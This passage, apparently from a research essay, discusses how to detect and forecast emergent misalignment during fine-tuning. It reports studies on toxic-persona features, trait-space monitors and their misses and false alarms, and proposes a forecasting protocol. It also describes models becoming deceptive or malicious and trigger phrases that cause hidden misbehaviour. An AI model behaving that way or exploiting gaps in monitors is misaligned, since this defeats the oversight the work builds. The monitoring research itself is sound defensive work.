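Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count bad answers. Researchers, including Rao and colleagues, often have another language model score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and they count a coherent answer as misaligned if it scores below 30. Suppose the average score falls by 10 points at every checkpoint, and individual scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

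| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Share of answers below 30 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

The average falls in a straight line, but the share of misaligned answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. An engineer who samples 400 answers per checkpoint would probably see no misaligned ones at the first two checkpoints.

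The choice of score also determines how well a linear forecast works. A straight line through the first three averages predicts the rest exactly. But the share grows 17-fold between checkpoints 2 and 3, so fitting a single growing mode to it would predict 38 percent at checkpoint 4 and 650 percent at checkpoint 5. As with 1/u in the small network, the right observable removes the apparent jump. An alarm would therefore have to use the forecast score instead of the eigenvalues.

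*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a similar argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. If a correct answer needs L correct tokens in a row, and each is correct with probability p, accuracy is about pᴸ. For 20 tokens, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 raises accuracy from 1 to 12 percent, and raising p to 0.99 raises it to 82 percent. More than 92 percent of the sudden abilities that others had reported on one large benchmark were measured with either an all-or-nothing match or a multiple-choice score.

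Replacing accuracy with a continuous measure does not always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked both accuracy and the probability of the correct choice on two exam benchmarks, and both improved markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.

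The average judge score may not help either. If every answer is either perfect or appalling, the average only measures the fraction that are appalling. The probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer would be more informative, because it can rise from one in a million to one in a thousand before any sampled answer looks wrong.

### Signals that might move first

Wang and colleagues found an internal signal that was more sensitive than their behavioral test. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature, named the "toxic persona", was active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better.

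They then trained separate models on 6,000 examples each, with different shares of bad data. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature therefore responds to a smaller share of bad data, but the experiment compared finished models, so it does not show that the feature rises earlier within a run. The behavioral test also used a threshold, so the probability of a harmful answer might have risen at 5 percent too.

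Changes in a model's style and persona may also precede a loss of alignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Lukas Arnold and Johannes Lörch found in 2025 that alignment deteriorated last during fine-tuning, after the changes in style and persona had peaked, and that it made up only about 3 percent of the total change in behavior. But harmless fine-tuning can also change a model's style, so an alarm based on style could go off in many safe runs.

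Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, proposed using made-up facts as an early warning of malicious behavior. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and mathematical data and tested it every two steps. With bad medical data, fabrication rose from step 2 and malicious behavior from steps 14 to 16. They report that fabrication rose 18 to 22 checkpoints earlier, but these onset times are only about seven checkpoints apart. With bad mathematical data, fabrication rose above 60 on a 100-point scale while malicious behavior stayed near zero, so the warning would have been a false alarm.

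Schreiber and Goldstein's results give little support to loss of truthfulness as an early sign. In five of their code runs, the model lost both alignment and truthfulness. The table shows the last safe step for each, which is the last step before a statistically significant decline.

| Run | Alignment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 8 |
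| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 32 |

Truthfulness declined first in only one of the five.

Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. These predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions. An engineer could use them to choose which questions to test most often, but not to predict when a run will go wrong.

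### A monitor tested at every checkpoint

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing test of a warning system in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, openness to correction, flattery and confidence. For harmlessness, for example, they averaged the activations under instructions to be safe and subtracted the average under instructions to ignore safety.

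Every 10 training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A random forest converted these seven numbers into an estimate of the current misalignment rate, and the alarm went off when the estimate exceeded 6 percent. They fitted the forest and set the threshold on 48 runs with four datasets, then tested the alarm on 36 runs with three new datasets and the same four models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

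| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of the shift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor detected misalignment very well but gave little advance notice. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before misalignment crossed 6 percent. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterward in four, so the median lead was zero. This is unsurprising because Nghiem and colleagues fitted the forest to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, not at a later one.

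All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so some may have been real early warnings. None of the 12 runs that stayed below 6 percent triggered an alarm. That is encouraging, but a monitor that raises false alarms in 20 percent of safe runs would still have about a 7 percent chance of raising none in 12 such runs.

The monitor also depended heavily on its calibration data. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without refitting, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16 percent. Even after refitting, the monitor failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

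### The missing Koopman test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use a Koopman fit to forecast a change of behavior during fine-tuning. Two studies come close. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) applies DMD to the way activations change from layer to layer in an untrained model. It estimates the risk that training will become unstable, but does not predict bad behavior. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) uses DMD to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts and responses, without forecasting how a model will change.

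A linear model could carry Nghiem and colleagues' seven measurements forward to estimate future misalignment, but their checkpoints are too far apart for this. If misalignment began at step 30, the engineer would have four snapshots, including the one at the start, which is too few to fit a seven-variable model. In the DeepSeek run that deteriorated after step 8, the engineer would have only the starting snapshot.

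1. Define the event before training. For example, the rate of deceptive answers must exceed that of a matched harmless run by 6 percentage points at two successive checkpoints. The harmless data should have the same prompts and answer lengths as the harmful data.
2. Write one harmful and one harmless answer to each of 100 fixed prompts. At every step, record the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. This needs no sampling and can detect a change while harmful answers are still very rare.
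3. Add the seven trait measurements and the training loss, and compress everything into about ten observables.
4. Fit one matrix to pairs of successive snapshots from many development runs, with a separate constant term for each run. The constant represents the steady push of that run's data, and the engineer estimates it from the run's first few steps.
5. At each step, forecast the observables 10 steps ahead and convert them into a misalignment rate. Use the development runs to choose the alarm threshold, then freeze it.
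6. Apply the frozen rule once to new datasets, new seeds and at least one new model. Report the share of changes it caught, the lead time, and the share of unchanged runs with any false alarm.

The event to forecast should be a specific behavior. Different kinds of misalignment may not rise together, so a single misalignment rate could hide an early rise in one behavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviors after fine-tuning and found that deception increased most consistently across models, but the extent and nature of the changes varied considerably.

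The false-alarm rate should be measured per run because each run has many chances for a false alarm. If 2 percent of safe checkpoints triggered alarms independently, 23 percent of runs with 13 safe checkpoints would have at least one. Checking at every step would raise that percentage unless the rule required several alarms in a row.

The useful runs are those near the boundary between aligned and misaligned outcomes. If every harmful dataset causes misalignment and every harmless one does not, the engineer can predict the outcome by reading the data. For insecure code, Wang and colleagues' results suggest using mixtures with 25 to 75 percent bad examples and repeating each mixture with many seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein found that Llama-3.1-70B became misaligned with one seed but not the other, so at least one suitable model exists.

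The test would need far more runs than most studies of emergent misalignment have used. Even with 100 unchanged runs, 5 false alarms would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 11 percent for the true false-alarm rate.

### Simpler methods to beat

The first baseline should be a straight line through the recent values of each log ratio, extended 10 steps. In their study of weight updates, Wang, Tang and Qi found that DMD and straight lines gave similar rankings of how predictable different parts of a network were, with a median rank correlation of 0.89. The matrix adds little if most of the warning comes from the trend in one well-chosen measurement.

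Another baseline is Nghiem and colleagues' monitor with a lower threshold, which would raise an alarm earlier without forecasting anything. A fair comparison would set both methods to the same false-alarm rate and compare their lead times.

Direct testing is the strongest competitor to forecasting. A fine-tuning run of 40 steps is so short that an engineer can finish it, test every saved checkpoint and release the last good one. In five of the seven code runs in which Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, this would have kept at least 90 percent of the task performance. They could not access GPT-4o's checkpoints, so they cut the learning rate to 3 percent of its default, which also requires no forecast. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

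A forecast would be more useful in a long reinforcement-learning run, where another week is expensive and the model may act in real systems while it is still training. Short fine-tuning runs would be a cheap first test, but success there would not show that the method works over a much longer run with changing data.

### What an alarm means when failures are rare

Two thirds of Nghiem and colleagues' test runs became dangerous because the researchers chose most of the data to cause misalignment. In ordinary fine-tuning, the share is probably much lower, and as with tipping points and loss spikes, that makes more of the alarms false. Suppose that 1 run in 50 changes, and that a warning system catches 90 percent of the changes and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other runs. Among 1,000 runs:

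- 20 change, and the system catches 18 of them.
- 980 do not change, and 49 of these trigger a false alarm.

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 percent, are correct. If two thirds of the runs changed, as in the experiment, 97 percent of the same system's alarms would be correct.

An alarm that is right 27 percent of the time would justify testing a run more thoroughly, but not throwing it away. Thoroughly testing the 67 flagged runs would take much less work than testing all 1,000. The two missed changes would be among the 933 runs without an alarm, where the risk is about 0.2 percent, compared with 2 percent overall. If the developer tests every model thoroughly before release anyway, the alarm saves time but does not reduce the number of bad models released, unless it catches something that those tests miss.

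Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few failures. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent would raise the share of correct alarms from 27 to about 65 percent. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent instead would increase that share only to 29 percent.

### New inputs after release

Even a perfect forecast of behavior on the fixed prompts may be no help in predicting behavior on others. Suppose two models give the same probabilities to every test answer throughout training and have the same average activations on the test prompts, but one behaves well everywhere and the other misbehaves when a certain phrase appears. Their snapshots are identical, so any fit gives them the same forecast. A larger dictionary calculated from the same measurements would not distinguish them either.

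Such triggers can come from fine-tuning itself. Tennant, Timm and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* that training a model to behave badly only under a certain condition can create a trigger for misalignment with less data. After release, users, tools and websites may supply inputs that no test included, and these can change the model's behavior even while its weights stay fixed. The trend of the weights during training may not help predict such a change. Even a gradual change in an agent's surroundings can be dangerous if it happens faster than the agent can adapt, as in rate-induced tipping.

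Engineers could detect some of these problems by refitting a small linear model every week to the logs of working agents. For each task, they could record the number of retries, the share of actions that a permission check blocks and the length of the context. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, showed that critical slowing down can reveal when an engineered feedback system is approaching instability. In an agent, the equivalent sign might be a slower return to normal after a failed tool call. If the disturbance once halved at every step and now takes five steps to halve, the eigenvalue has risen from 0.5 to 0.87.

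Harder tasks could also slow recovery, so the engineer should run the agent on a fixed set of tasks in a test environment. If recovery slows there too, the agent or its tools have probably changed. If it slows only in the live logs, a change in the mix of tasks is a more likely cause. As another check, the engineer could measure the residual of last week's model on this week's logs, although an ordinary software update could raise it as much as a dangerous change.

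None of this would predict an agent's first response to a new trigger, just as a group's earlier records may contain no sign of its first cheat. But the engineer could check the logs for new kinds of input the agent has begun to receive, add examples of them to the fixed prompts, and test the current model on them without waiting for a trend to appear.
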